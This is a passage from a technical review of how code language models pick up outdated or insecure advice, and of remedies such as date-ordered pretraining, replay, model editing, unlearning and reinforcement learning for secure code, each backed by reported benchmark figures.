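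The model trained with dates scored 29.6 and the one trained without them scored 28.1. On questions about 2019 and 2020, which came after the training data ended, they scored 22.2 and 19.8. The model without dates often gave whichever name had been most prominent over the whole period. The model with dates also learned new articles in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining took, without losing the older facts.

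Most models train without such labels, and their knowledge lags behind their data. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that its answers about frequently changing facts were most accurate for 2019. They then picked 5,000 questions the model could already get right some of the time and fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers. On new questions that didn't mention a date, its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%. The model had evidently learned many of the newer answers but was giving older ones, much as the models in PinTrace chose library releases from well before their cutoffs.

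### Training on the web in date order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, tested whether the order of the training text could remove this lag. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters, each on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web. One model trained on the copies in order from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens per year. The other trained on a shuffled mixture of copies from 2020 to 2024.

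The test had 7,167 questions about facts that changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, mostly concerning sports teams, awards and public offices. One asked who was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The model had to pick from four answers, and the wrong ones were often right for a neighbouring year. Guessing would score about 25%. The ordered model did best on recent years:

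| Year in the question | Ordered model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% |
| 2019 | 33.2% |
| 2020 | 32.4% |
| 2021 | 33.8% |
| 2022 | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% |
| 2024 | 38.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% |

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and fell almost to chance on questions about 2024. Training on more shuffled text didn't help, since versions trained on an eighth as much text showed nearly the same pattern. Published models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 also got worse as the questions became more recent. Larger models in the same family scored higher overall but declined in the same way. On questions about 2023 onwards, the ordered model beat even much larger models.

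On a collection of standard tests of general ability, the model trained in date order trailed the shuffled model for at least half of training but caught up in the final third. The early deficit seems partly due to older web pages. When the researchers finished training the 2021 version on pages from 2024 instead of 2021, its score rose from 71.7% to 73.2%.

The unequal date ranges complicate the comparison. The ordered model trained on pages from 2025, which the shuffled model never saw and which must contain plenty about 2024. But the researchers also tested versions of the ordered model that stopped at the end of each year, and each did best on the year just before its data ended. The extra year can't explain why the shuffled model, whose data ran to 2024, performed about as well as the versions that stopped in 2020 and 2021.

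I'd be more worried about how low the scores are.

 

Even the best figure is only about 14 points above chance. When the model had to write its own answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 on the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 on the less popular half. An advisory with a few dozen copies is probably more like the subjects in the less popular half, so training in date order may help it little without extra copies.

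The ordered model also forgot some of what it had learned. Its accuracy on 2018 to 2020 was four to six points below its accuracy on 2024, and two attempts to fix this did not work well. Averaging the weights of all eight yearly versions equally gave accuracies of 29.7% for 2018 and 23.7% for 2025, both lower than the final model's. Using pages from 2020 for half of the last 30,000 steps recovered a little of the older knowledge but lowered the scores for 2021 to 2025.

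### Why late text counts for more

Part of the reason is the way the usual training method, AdamW, updates a model. At each step it shrinks all the weights slightly and then adds a change based on the current text. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use this to calculate how much step $i$ contributes to the final weights after $T$ steps:

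$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $\lambda$ controls the shrinking. If the learning rate is constant, every later step reduces an earlier contribution by the same factor. Fabre and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.025$ for most of training, and training on each year of pages took about 75,000 steps. After one more year of pages, a contribution therefore falls to $(1-0.000025)^{75{,}000}$, or about 15%, of its original size, and after two it falls to about 2%. Knowledge fades more slowly, because newer pages repeat much of what older pages contained.

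The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, which makes the last updates small. To find where selected text helps most, Bergsma and colleagues trained models on 50 billion tokens and placed 5 billion tokens of code-rich text at one of ten positions. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best position was just before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the best position was slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also warns against putting the most recent data in the very last phase.

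Many developers already finish pretraining on a smaller selection of high-quality, specialised or recent text. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs on the timing of this stage, most of which used mathematical text as the selected data. Saving all of the selected text for the end worked better than mixing it with ordinary text earlier when the learning rate was constant, but worse when the rate fell throughout the stage. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the selected text was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained it.

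Smaller experiments fit this pattern. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding curated text to the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate fell late and sharply, but slightly hurt when it fell gradually. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that saving the target text for the end hurt when the learning rate fell gradually. A developer who simply adds the newest advisories to the end of a standard run could be giving them the weakest updates.

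### Facts that change from one version to the next

The timing experiments measured how well models learned a type of text, such as mathematics, rather than which of two conflicting answers they gave. Zhao and Zhu (2026) studied conflicting answers in *Specialists Learn Faster*, using invented biographies of people who changed jobs between 2000 and 2024. Small models that trained on each person's records in date order gave the latest answers but quickly forgot the earlier ones. Models that trained on shuffled, dated records did well on every year when the question included the year.

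Their explanation suggests that date labels and date order partly work against each other. Let $F$ be a fact, such as a person's employer, $Y$ the year and $V$ the answer. Knowing the year can lower the prediction loss by at most the mutual information $I(V;Y\mid F)$, which measures how much the year reveals about the answer when we already know which fact is being asked about. In date order, neighbouring records of a person usually agree, so the mutual information is close to zero and the model gains little from using the year. In shuffled text, records with different employers appear close together, and the model needs the year to tell them apart.

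Zhao and Zhu got most of both benefits by shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in order. The model answered questions about both the past and the present well. It also needed 16% to 44% fewer steps to learn a later change than a model trained on the same records in fully shuffled order, which would help a developer who adds corrections regularly.

They repeated the experiment with invented software tools whose web addresses and other details changed between versions. The model answered 98–99% of questions about the latest version correctly and kept its knowledge of older ones. This experiment is the closest to the problem of outdated code, and its result is encouraging. But every record of a new version contained the new details, whereas real web pages from 2026 still contain plenty of code from 2023.

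### Which year a model assumes

Training order may also affect which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense. Across 13 models, the year at which "was" changed to "is" or "will" fell, on average, within about ten months of the training cutoff. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that year moved from 2021 to 2023 after a final pretraining stage on a smaller, selected data mixture.

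The model's answer when asked directly for the current year came mainly from fine-tuning and was easy to change. When the researchers stated a different year in the prompt, a version of the same model trained to use such statements gave that year exactly for 94.6% of the 351 years they tried. The year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time, while the best of the other models they tested reached 53%. A late pretraining stage can therefore shift an assumption that a prompt often can't, although a date in the prompt did lead models to name newer office-holders in many of the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied.

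A model can have an up-to-date sense of the year but outdated facts. The larger OLMo 2 has a cutoff of December 2023, and its verbs implied that the year was 2024, but the versions of Wikipedia articles it predicted best dated from September 2018.

### Old text in new web crawls

The Wikipedia measure comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which collected monthly versions of about 5,000 articles and checked which versions each model predicted best. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. This was because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were versions from before 2023, and many came from copies elsewhere on the web.

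A crawl date records when a page was copied, not when it was written. A dependency file from 2023 that pins `requests==2.31.0` can turn up in a 2026 crawl and be placed among the newest training documents.

The 15% figure allows a rough estimate of the effect of date order. Suppose that each of eight years of crawls contains the same number of version pins for a library. The corrected release accounts for 60% of the pins in the newest year, 20% in the year before and none earlier. In shuffled training, it makes up 10% of all the pins. If training runs in date order and each year counts 15% as much as the year after it, the corrected release gets about 54% of the total weight, enough to become the most likely answer. But if its share is only 10% in the newest year and 5% in the year before, date order raises it from about 2% to 9%. At best, training on new text last brings a model close to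 the advice in the newest text.

Ordering documents by when they were written would help, and for code, the version histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus searched already record when each change was made. But people still write new documents that repeat old advice. In the comments on the vulnerable Node.js file server, the mistaken assurances came after the warnings, so training in date order would favour the assurances.

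### When later text overwrites the correction

A correction also remains the newest text only for a while. The next year's crawl may contain thousands of old pins and few copies of the advisory, so continued training can undo what the model learned from the correction. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some older text into each new round of training.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested replay by training models on 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024, one after another. Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web. Taking half of each month's tokens from earlier crawls greatly reduced the forgetting and improved predictions of the manual for NumPy, a long-established numerical library. But it worsened predictions of the manual for PyTorch, which is much newer, and of answers on Stack Overflow. The right amount of old text therefore depends on the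 subject, and a developer can't determine it from dates alone.

Replaying only the corrections would bring back less outdated text. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a schedule that could suit them. It regularly checks how well the model still predicts each old example and replays the poorly remembered ones sooner than the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this with security advisories. Replaying only corrections would require a list of them, which sorting by date was meant to avoid, but public vulnerability databases already provide much of that list.

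## The case for editing or unlearning single facts

The May 2024 advisory for the requests library mainly changed the advice about which release to install. Almost everything else a model might have learned about the library was still true. Repeating a training run over trillions of tokens to change that one piece of advice seems wasteful. Model editing instead adjusts the trained model to give the new answer, and unlearning trains it to stop giving the old one.

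With both methods, the correction also doesn't have to compete with the million outdated copies, because the finished model no longer trains on them. A developer can apply either method on the day a flaw is disclosed, even long after the knowledge cutoff. Lin and colleagues' method for deprecated functions took an average of 3.8 seconds per edit, using small models and consumer graphics cards. At that speed, one edit for each of the 6,947 flaws in the earlier example would take a little over seven hours.

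### How an edit promotes a new function

Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three code models and then improved the best method. Their examples were unfinished Python functions that a model always completed with a deprecated call. In one, `svd_basis` centres a set of points, and the model continues with `torch.svd`. The edit should make it write `torch.linalg.svd` instead.

The method first decides which weights to change. These models consist of 18 to 36 layers, and the researchers measured how much each layer matters for the new name. They gave the model the unfinished code and calculated the loss $L$ only on the tokens of `torch.linalg.svd`. The gradient of $L$ with respect to a weight shows how strongly a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. The score of layer $i$, which has $n$ editable weights $w_{i,j}$, is the average squared gradient:

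$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i,j}}\right)^2.$$

Some layers score highly for every function. They presumably hold general knowledge about code, so the method doesn't change them. It picks the four or eight other layers that matter most for the given function. It then trains small matrices added to those layers, with 30 passes over the example, to make the new name more likely.

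The researchers tested each edit on the original code, on a version with superficial changes such as new variable names, and on a different program that needed the same function. To look for side effects, they checked whether the model still chose the same functions as before in unrelated snippets that resembled the original. They also used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests.

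| | Qwen2.5-Coder (3B) | CodeGemma (2B) | DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated functions | 75 | 71 | 76 |
| New function in the original code | 98.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| New function in reworded code | 90.8% | 81.8% | 93.0% |
| New function in a different program | 74.3% | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Same function in unrelated code, before and after the edit | 99.3%, 88.1% | 99.5%, 85.8% | 86.4%, 80.0% |
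| HumanEval, before and after | 46.9%, 46.3% | 31.1%, 31.7% | 29.9%, 29.3% |

These are good results for a few seconds of training, but the success rates measure only whether the new name appears. In different programs, the edited models matched the original programmer's whole line in only 10% to 21% of cases. Many of the other lines may be fine, since a call can have several valid arguments, but the researchers didn't run the code.

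Protecting the general layers made a large difference. When the same kind of training could change every layer, only 49% to 55% of the unrelated completions kept the same function, and Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score fell to 36.6%. ROME, a method for editing facts such as the name of a president, produced the new function in the original code no more than 2% of the time. It relies on finding where a model stores the link between a subject and an object, and unfinished code has no clear subject.

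Adding a new answer can also leave the old one in place. GRACE, another of the ten methods, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores corrections in a separate memory. It uses a correction when a prompt is similar enough to a stored one; otherwise, the model behaves as it did before the edit. With GRACE, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the new function for 97.8% of the original prompts but only 6.3% of the reworded ones.

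### How unlearning suppresses the old function

Unlearning aims for a result similar to removing documents before training, but it starts from a model that has already learned from them. Liu and colleagues argue that unlearning suits code better than model editing does, because a programmer can often complete the same code in several ways and only the deprecated one needs to be removed. They tested eight unlearning methods on three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

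The method with the best balance, gradient difference, uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains completions in which the model used a deprecated function. For each of these, the retain set contains one of the model's other completions of the same code, with the non-deprecated function that it had used most often there. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}},$$

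which makes the deprecated completions less likely and the retained ones more likely. The retain set protects the model's other abilities, but it contains only functions that the model already used. If the recommended replacement isn't among them, this training does nothing to teach it.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, address this by also showing the model a correct answer. For each deprecated completion, they prepared a corrected one, usually by having another language model rewrite the code. One part of their loss suppresses the deprecated completion. In one version, it removes the probability of the deprecated token and shares it among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. The other part makes the model prefer the corrected completion:

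$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma\left(\bar{\ell}^{\,+} - \bar{\ell}^{\,-}\right).$$

Here $\bar{\ell}^{\,+}$ and $\bar{\ell}^{\,-}$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the corrected and deprecated completions, and $\sigma$ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the corrected completion becomes more likely relative to the deprecated one.

They tested this on four models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 145 pairs of old and new functions. The results for StarCoder2, a model with 3 billion parameters, show how much the second part contributes:

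| | Deprecated function | Recommended function | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% |
| Suppression only | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
| Suppression and contrast | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

With suppression alone, the model mostly avoided the deprecated function by writing something other than its replacement. Some of those answers may be valid, but the method doesn't ensure it. The table also covers code from the forget set itself. On other code, from projects that had already switched to the new functions, the four models used deprecated ones only 4.9% to 10.8% of the time before unlearning, so there was much less room for improvement.

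Tran and colleagues neither included a separate set of ordinary code to preserve the models' other abilities nor measured the effect on unrelated function calls. With this version of the method, HumanEval scores fell in all four models, including from 41.8% to 40.4% in DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.0% to 15.2% in StarCoder2. Tran and colleagues call the losses minor, but StarCoder2 lost more than 15% of its original score.

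### One function under both methods

Liu and colleagues followed `torch.norm` through editing and unlearning, using the program mentioned earlier that checks whether an object is close to its goal. The editing method was the one from Lin and colleagues. Each version of the model completed the code five times:

| Version of the model | `torch.norm` (deprecated) | `torch.linalg.norm` (recommended) | Something else |
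|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After editing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| After gradient difference | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After training on random labels | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Editing produced the recommended function every time but removed the other solutions, such as comparing the coordinates one by one. Gradient difference removed the deprecated function and kept some variety. Training on random labels, which pairs the unfinished code with unrelated answers, was the harshest unlearning method in the study. It removed the unsafe answer, but four of its five completions were empty and the other made no sense in that program.

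A vulnerable release has fewer good alternatives than a function does, so pushing the model towards a single answer may do less harm with releases. But the right answer keeps changing, and an edit that replaced requests 2.31.0 with 2.32.0 would have been out of date by June 2025. The three studies of code models tested only function names, so how well either method works on version numbers is still unknown.

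### Many functions in one model

Across all their functions, Liu and colleagues found a much starker trade-off. The first two columns of results below come from code that they had held back from training:

| Model | Version | Deprecated function | Recommended function | Unrelated code with the same function | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Original | 33.9% | 20.0% | – | 51.8% |
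| | Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 95.2% | 51.2% |
| | Editing | 0.7% | 86.2% | 43.0% | 4.3% |
| StarCoder2 | Original | 28.1% | 14.5% | – | 31.7% |
| | Gradient difference | 3.8% | 15.1% | 85.2% | 31.1% |
| | Editing | 0.3% | 35.8% | 56.6% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Original | 30.3% | 16.7% | – | 57.3% |
| | Gradient difference | 2.3% | 19.6% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| | Editing | 0.5% | 77.4% | 43.3% | 0.0% |

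Editing promoted the new functions far more strongly, but it nearly destroyed the models' ability to program. When Lin and colleagues tested the same method, HumanEval scores barely changed. The set-ups differ, since even the original DeepSeek-Coder scored 29.9% in one study and 57.3% in the other. The most likely explanation for the collapse is the number of edits made to one model. Lin and colleagues seem to have tested edits one at a time, while Liu and colleagues describe theirs as large-scale.

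Protecting the general layers may not be enough when editing many functions. Lin and colleagues left 8 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 36 layers unchanged, and editing each function changes 8 of the other 28. With the same settings, editing 81 functions would change each of those 28 layers about 23 times on average, so no layer would be specific to one function any more.

Gradient difference did much less damage, but it often failed to teach the replacement. In StarCoder2, the deprecated functions' share fell by 24 percentage points, but the recommended functions' share rose by less than one point. Results also varied by library. After unlearning, Qwen2.5-Coder still used the deprecated function in 21.2% of completions for SciPy, a library for scientific computing, compared with 2.4% for the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

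Unlearning worked worst on functions deprecated after a model's knowledge cutoff. After unlearning, StarCoder2 still used these functions 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier, and wrote the recommended replacement only 2.3% of the time. StarCoder2 had only three such functions, but DeepSeek-Coder, which had seven, also kept using them far more often than functions deprecated earlier. New vulnerabilities pose the same difficulty, because the training data of a model already in use predates the advisory.

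Editing has an advantage here because it supplies the new answer. Lin and colleagues found that the date of deprecation made little difference to their edits, except for slightly lower success in different programs. However, only six of their functions were deprecated after a cutoff.

### Thousands of successive edits

A developer who edits a model after every important advisory could soon make thousands of changes to the same weights. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on general-knowledge questions, using three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Even single edits were less reliable than earlier papers had reported. Those papers typically gave success rates of about 96%, but the edited Llama 2 answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly.

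Much of the difference came from lenient scoring. Earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it went along and cut off the answer at the right length. Without that help, an edited model might write "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then keep repeating the name. In one comparison on Llama 3, a fine-tuning method's success rate fell from 100% to 20% when the model had to end its own answers.

Rewording the question lowered success further. The average across models and methods fell from 38.9% to 35.1% on the researchers' own questions, and from 55.7% to 28.3% on CounterFact, an established editing benchmark. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate was 9.3%. The fine-tuning method did best at 40.5%, but the models it produced scored no more than 20.4% on unrelated questions.

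Newer methods hold up far better. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied several that share one technique. Gradients from different edits tend to have a common component, so thousands of updates can add up to a large drift in one direction. These methods keep a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the gradients from all the edits so far, and replace each new gradient $v$ with

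$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v-m}{s}.$$

Subtracting the mean leaves mostly what is specific to the new edit, and penalizing large changes limits the size of the update. Estimates of the mean and standard deviation improve as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones succeed. The researchers' own method, StableEdit, adds a few warm-up edits and corrects for correlations between parts of the gradient.

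They made 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B in batches of 100. MEMIT is an older method, and UltraEdit is an earlier one that uses the running averages:

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 44.5% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UltraEdit | 85.3% | 80.8% | 47.4% |
| StableEdit | 87.4% | 82.9% | 50.3% |

On another set of facts, three models still scored 71% to 75% after 500,000 edits with StableEdit, and 65% to 68% on reworded questions. Llama 3 stayed close to its original performance on five language-understanding tests through 30,000 edits. StableEdit took 0.10 seconds per edit on that model, so 6,947 edits would take about 12 minutes.

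Other recent work suggests the collapse is avoidable. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that older methods sharply damaged general abilities after 5,000 edits, while its own method kept most of those abilities close to their original level after 10,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the damage to updates that distort the most important directions in a model's weight matrices, and reduces it by filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions.

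The number of corrections in a year is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle to editing simple facts, but the evidence doesn't carry over directly to code. Mistral scored 44.5% before any editing, so either it could already answer many of the questions or the test gave partial credit, which Yang and colleagues found can inflate results. The tests of general ability also didn't cover programming, the ability that collapsed when Liu and colleagues edited dozens of functions.

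Results can also vary widely with the set-up. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the older method AlphaEdit scored 86% after 20,000 edits to Llama 3. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports only 2% for AlphaEdit after 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, on questions from the same dataset. In the *MEMOIR* test, GRACE retained 99% of its edits but answered only 28% of reworded questions, much as it had failed on reworded code. *MEMOIR*'s own method scored 87% on the original questions and 78% on the reworded ones.

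### Whether the old answer comes back

Neither study of unlearning trained its models further afterwards, so there is no direct evidence on whether the deprecated functions would return. One reason to expect that some would is that Liu and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices instead. The old knowledge is therefore still in the original weights, and removing the matrices restores the original model, including its deprecated functions. This is useful if a correction turns out to be wrong.

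Gradient difference changed the models' internal activity very little, which helps explain why they kept their other abilities. The small change also suggests that unlearning may have suppressed the models' knowledge of the deprecated functions more than erased it. The earlier experiment on "forgotten" facts also suggests suppression, since those facts were still partly in the model.

Ordinary code still contains the old functions, so further training on it would make the model more likely to write them again. A developer would do best to leave unlearning until other training is finished, and to repeat the tests after every later update.

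### Who can edit a model

All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so only the owner of a closed model can use them on it. Anyone with the necessary hardware can edit an open-weight model, but every organisation that runs its own copy has to apply the edits and repeat them when it moves to a new model. The experiments on code used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models have. For closed models, Lin and colleagues recommend replacing outdated calls after the model has finished writing.

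## The case for training models to write secure code in general

Editing changes one answer at a time, so someone has to prepare a correction for every flaw. Most new vulnerabilities, however, are new instances of known types of weakness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, drew their training data from a database of 18,945 vulnerable C and C++ functions, which fall under only 150 types of weakness (CWEs). A model that reliably avoided path traversal would need no separate correction for the Node.js file server that many projects copied, or for later programs with the same mistake.

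General training also covers code that no advisory will ever mention. When a model writes a new program, there is no CVE for it and no fixed version to copy. General training also directly targets the failure that extra copies of a correction do least to fix, in which a model can explain a weakness but still writes code that contains it.

### Putting the loss on the fix

The early methods trained on pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. In 2023, He and Vechev published SVEN, and in 2024 a group that included both of them published SafeCoder. According to *JevVibe* (2026), SVEN learns a set of numbers that act as a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, while SafeCoder fine-tunes the model itself.

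A fix usually changes very little of a program, so ordinary training on the fixed version would spend most of its effort on code that was never wrong. Both methods therefore use a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for the tokens in the part that the fix changed and 0 for the rest. The basic loss on a fixed program $x$ is

$$L_{\text{fixed}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the request and all the code before token $t$. SafeCoder adds a term for the flawed version $x'$, which makes the code that the fix removed less likely:

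$$L_{\text{flawed}} = -\sum_t m'_t \log\bigl(1 - P(x'_t \mid x'_{<t})\bigr).$$

This upweights individual tokens. The repaired MiniUPnP function has about 40 words and symbols, of which the fix added four. Those four make up a tenth of the terms in the loss in ordinary training, and all of them under a mask that selects only the fix. In a function ten times as long, the same mask would multiply their share by 100 instead of 10.

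Newer tests of the two methods have given mixed results. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, ran both on five code models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. SVEN raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure for three of the models, and SafeCoder for only two. (The researchers were comparing them with a method of their own.)

Chen and colleagues try to place the training signal where a flaw begins. They took 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions and had another language model mark the points where an unsafe choice would be easy. One such point comes just before a program copies a string, where it could call `strcpy`, which doesn't check whether the text fits, or `strncpy`, which takes a limit. The model in training continues the program from that point, and its continuation $y'$ serves as the wrong answer to set against the repaired function $y$:

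$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(f(y)-f(y'))}\right), \qquad f(y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model from the previous round of training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the update. The two programs are identical up to the marked point, so the shared tokens cancel out of $f(y)-f(y')$ and only the tokens after that point affect the loss. After this training, CodeLlama-7B passed 75.8% of Python security tests, compared with 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published algorithm treats every continuation as a wrong answer without checking that it is unsafe, so it may sometimes penalise a good alternative.

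Reinforcement learning can use the same idea. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, had a teacher model read each program that the student wrote and list the tokens $T$ that implement a protection, such as a bounds check. For a program of $L$ tokens, the reward for token $t_j$ is

$$r(t_j) = r_{\text{orig}}(t_j) + \alpha\,[\,t_j \in T\,] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,[\,\text{program is vulnerable}\,],$$

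where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{orig}}$ is the usual reward, $\alpha$ is a fixed bonus and $r_{\text{global}}$ is a penalty that depends on the number and severity of the flaws.

The training set had 2,500 tasks covering 14 types of software weakness (CWEs), some for fine-tuning the model to find and repair flaws and the rest for reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote correct and secure C and C++ programs 32.7% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning lowered that to 30.8% without the token rewards and raised it to 38.5% with them.

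Under this equation, a program with many checks and one exploitable hole could score higher than a short program that is safe. Summed over a whole program, the penalty for being vulnerable is the same at any length, but the bonus grows with every protective token.

### Judging whether code is secure

Reinforcement learning needs a way to judge thousands of new programs. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, argue that scanners are too slow for this, recognise only certain weaknesses and often need code that compiles. The team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge and told it which CWE to look for in each program.

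On four sets of labelled code, the judge found 81% of the flaws, but 41% of its alarms were false. It did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older commercial models.

A judge that looks only for flaws would give full marks to an empty program, so Wu and colleagues also compare each program with what the model wrote before training. The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}}).$$

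Correct formatting earns 1 point, and code judged secure earns 2. The length term is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and falls to −2 for drastic changes. The term $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the program's structure matches the original.

A model that adds a missing check and keeps 80% structural similarity receives a reward of $1 + 2 + 1 + 2 \times 1 \times 1.8 = 7.6$. Leaving the flawed program unchanged gives 2, and an empty answer in the right format gives −3. This design discourages the most obvious way to cheat, but it also discourages fixes that require reorganising the program.

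The training used 24,000 programming requests designed to elicit code with 24 kinds of security weakness. The share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code judged safe rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. Without the judge's reward, almost all of that gain disappeared.

Quan and colleagues' results show why the choice of judge matters when measuring progress too. CodeLMSec, one of their tests, checks programs with a scanner. CWEval runs each program to see whether it works and whether an attack succeeds:

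| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Secure in CodeLMSec | Correct and secure in CWEval (C and C++) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 28.9% |
| SafeCoder | 87.2% | 19.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without token rewards | 84.5% | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then token rewards | 88.7% | 38.5% |

With SafeCoder, the scanner score improved by 11 points while the share of programs that were both usable and safe fell by almost 10. Broken programs may simply give a scanner less to find, so this doesn't prove that the model had learned to fool it. But a developer who looked only at the scanner score would have chosen a worse model.

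Scanners can also miss weaknesses. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* used a custom detector for some flaws in Go code because the scanner CodeQL overlooked them. It reports that fine-tuning four models reduced the total severity of weaknesses by 75.5% to 82.8%, much more than the best prompt did. However, each training set had only 54 examples, written for the same ten scenarios as the test. The result shows that a model can learn ten repairs from very little data, but not whether it learned anything more general. Some repairs also introduced new weaknesses, often in the code added to check user input.

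### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

How much do models already know about insecure code? TOSSS, the March 2026 benchmark in which Damie and colleagues had 14 models choose between a flawed function and its fix, avoids scanners by using real fixes from the CVE catalogue. They asked which version a model preferred and, separately, which was more secure, for Java as well as for C and C++. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of pairs in which they chose the fix:

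| Model | Preferred, C/C++ | Preferred, Java | More secure, C/C++ | More secure, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.6% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2% | 73.8% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Codestral 2508 | 68.0% | 64.6% | 60.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 64.4% | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
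| Mistral Large 2512 | 48.0% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 58.8% |

Each score comes from 500 pairs, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but larger ones are informative. Codestral and Qwen3 Coder Next, the two models built specifically for programming, finished in the bottom four when the prompt didn't mention security. Damie and colleagues suggest that the developers of these two models concentrated on making code work. Anthropic's models improved with each newer or larger version tested.

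Damie and colleagues argue that a model which can't pick out the secure version of a piece of code is unlikely to write it. But a model that can pick it out may still fail to write it. Choosing is easier because both versions are in the prompt, and often one visibly contains an extra check. A model that picks whichever version has more checks would do well without identifying the flaw. When a model writes a function from scratch, nothing in the prompt shows which check might be missing.

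A model can also learn to write safer code even if it is poor at detecting flaws. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as a detector, it found only 11% of the flaws. Reinforcement learning still made the model's own code safer, because a separate model judged that code.

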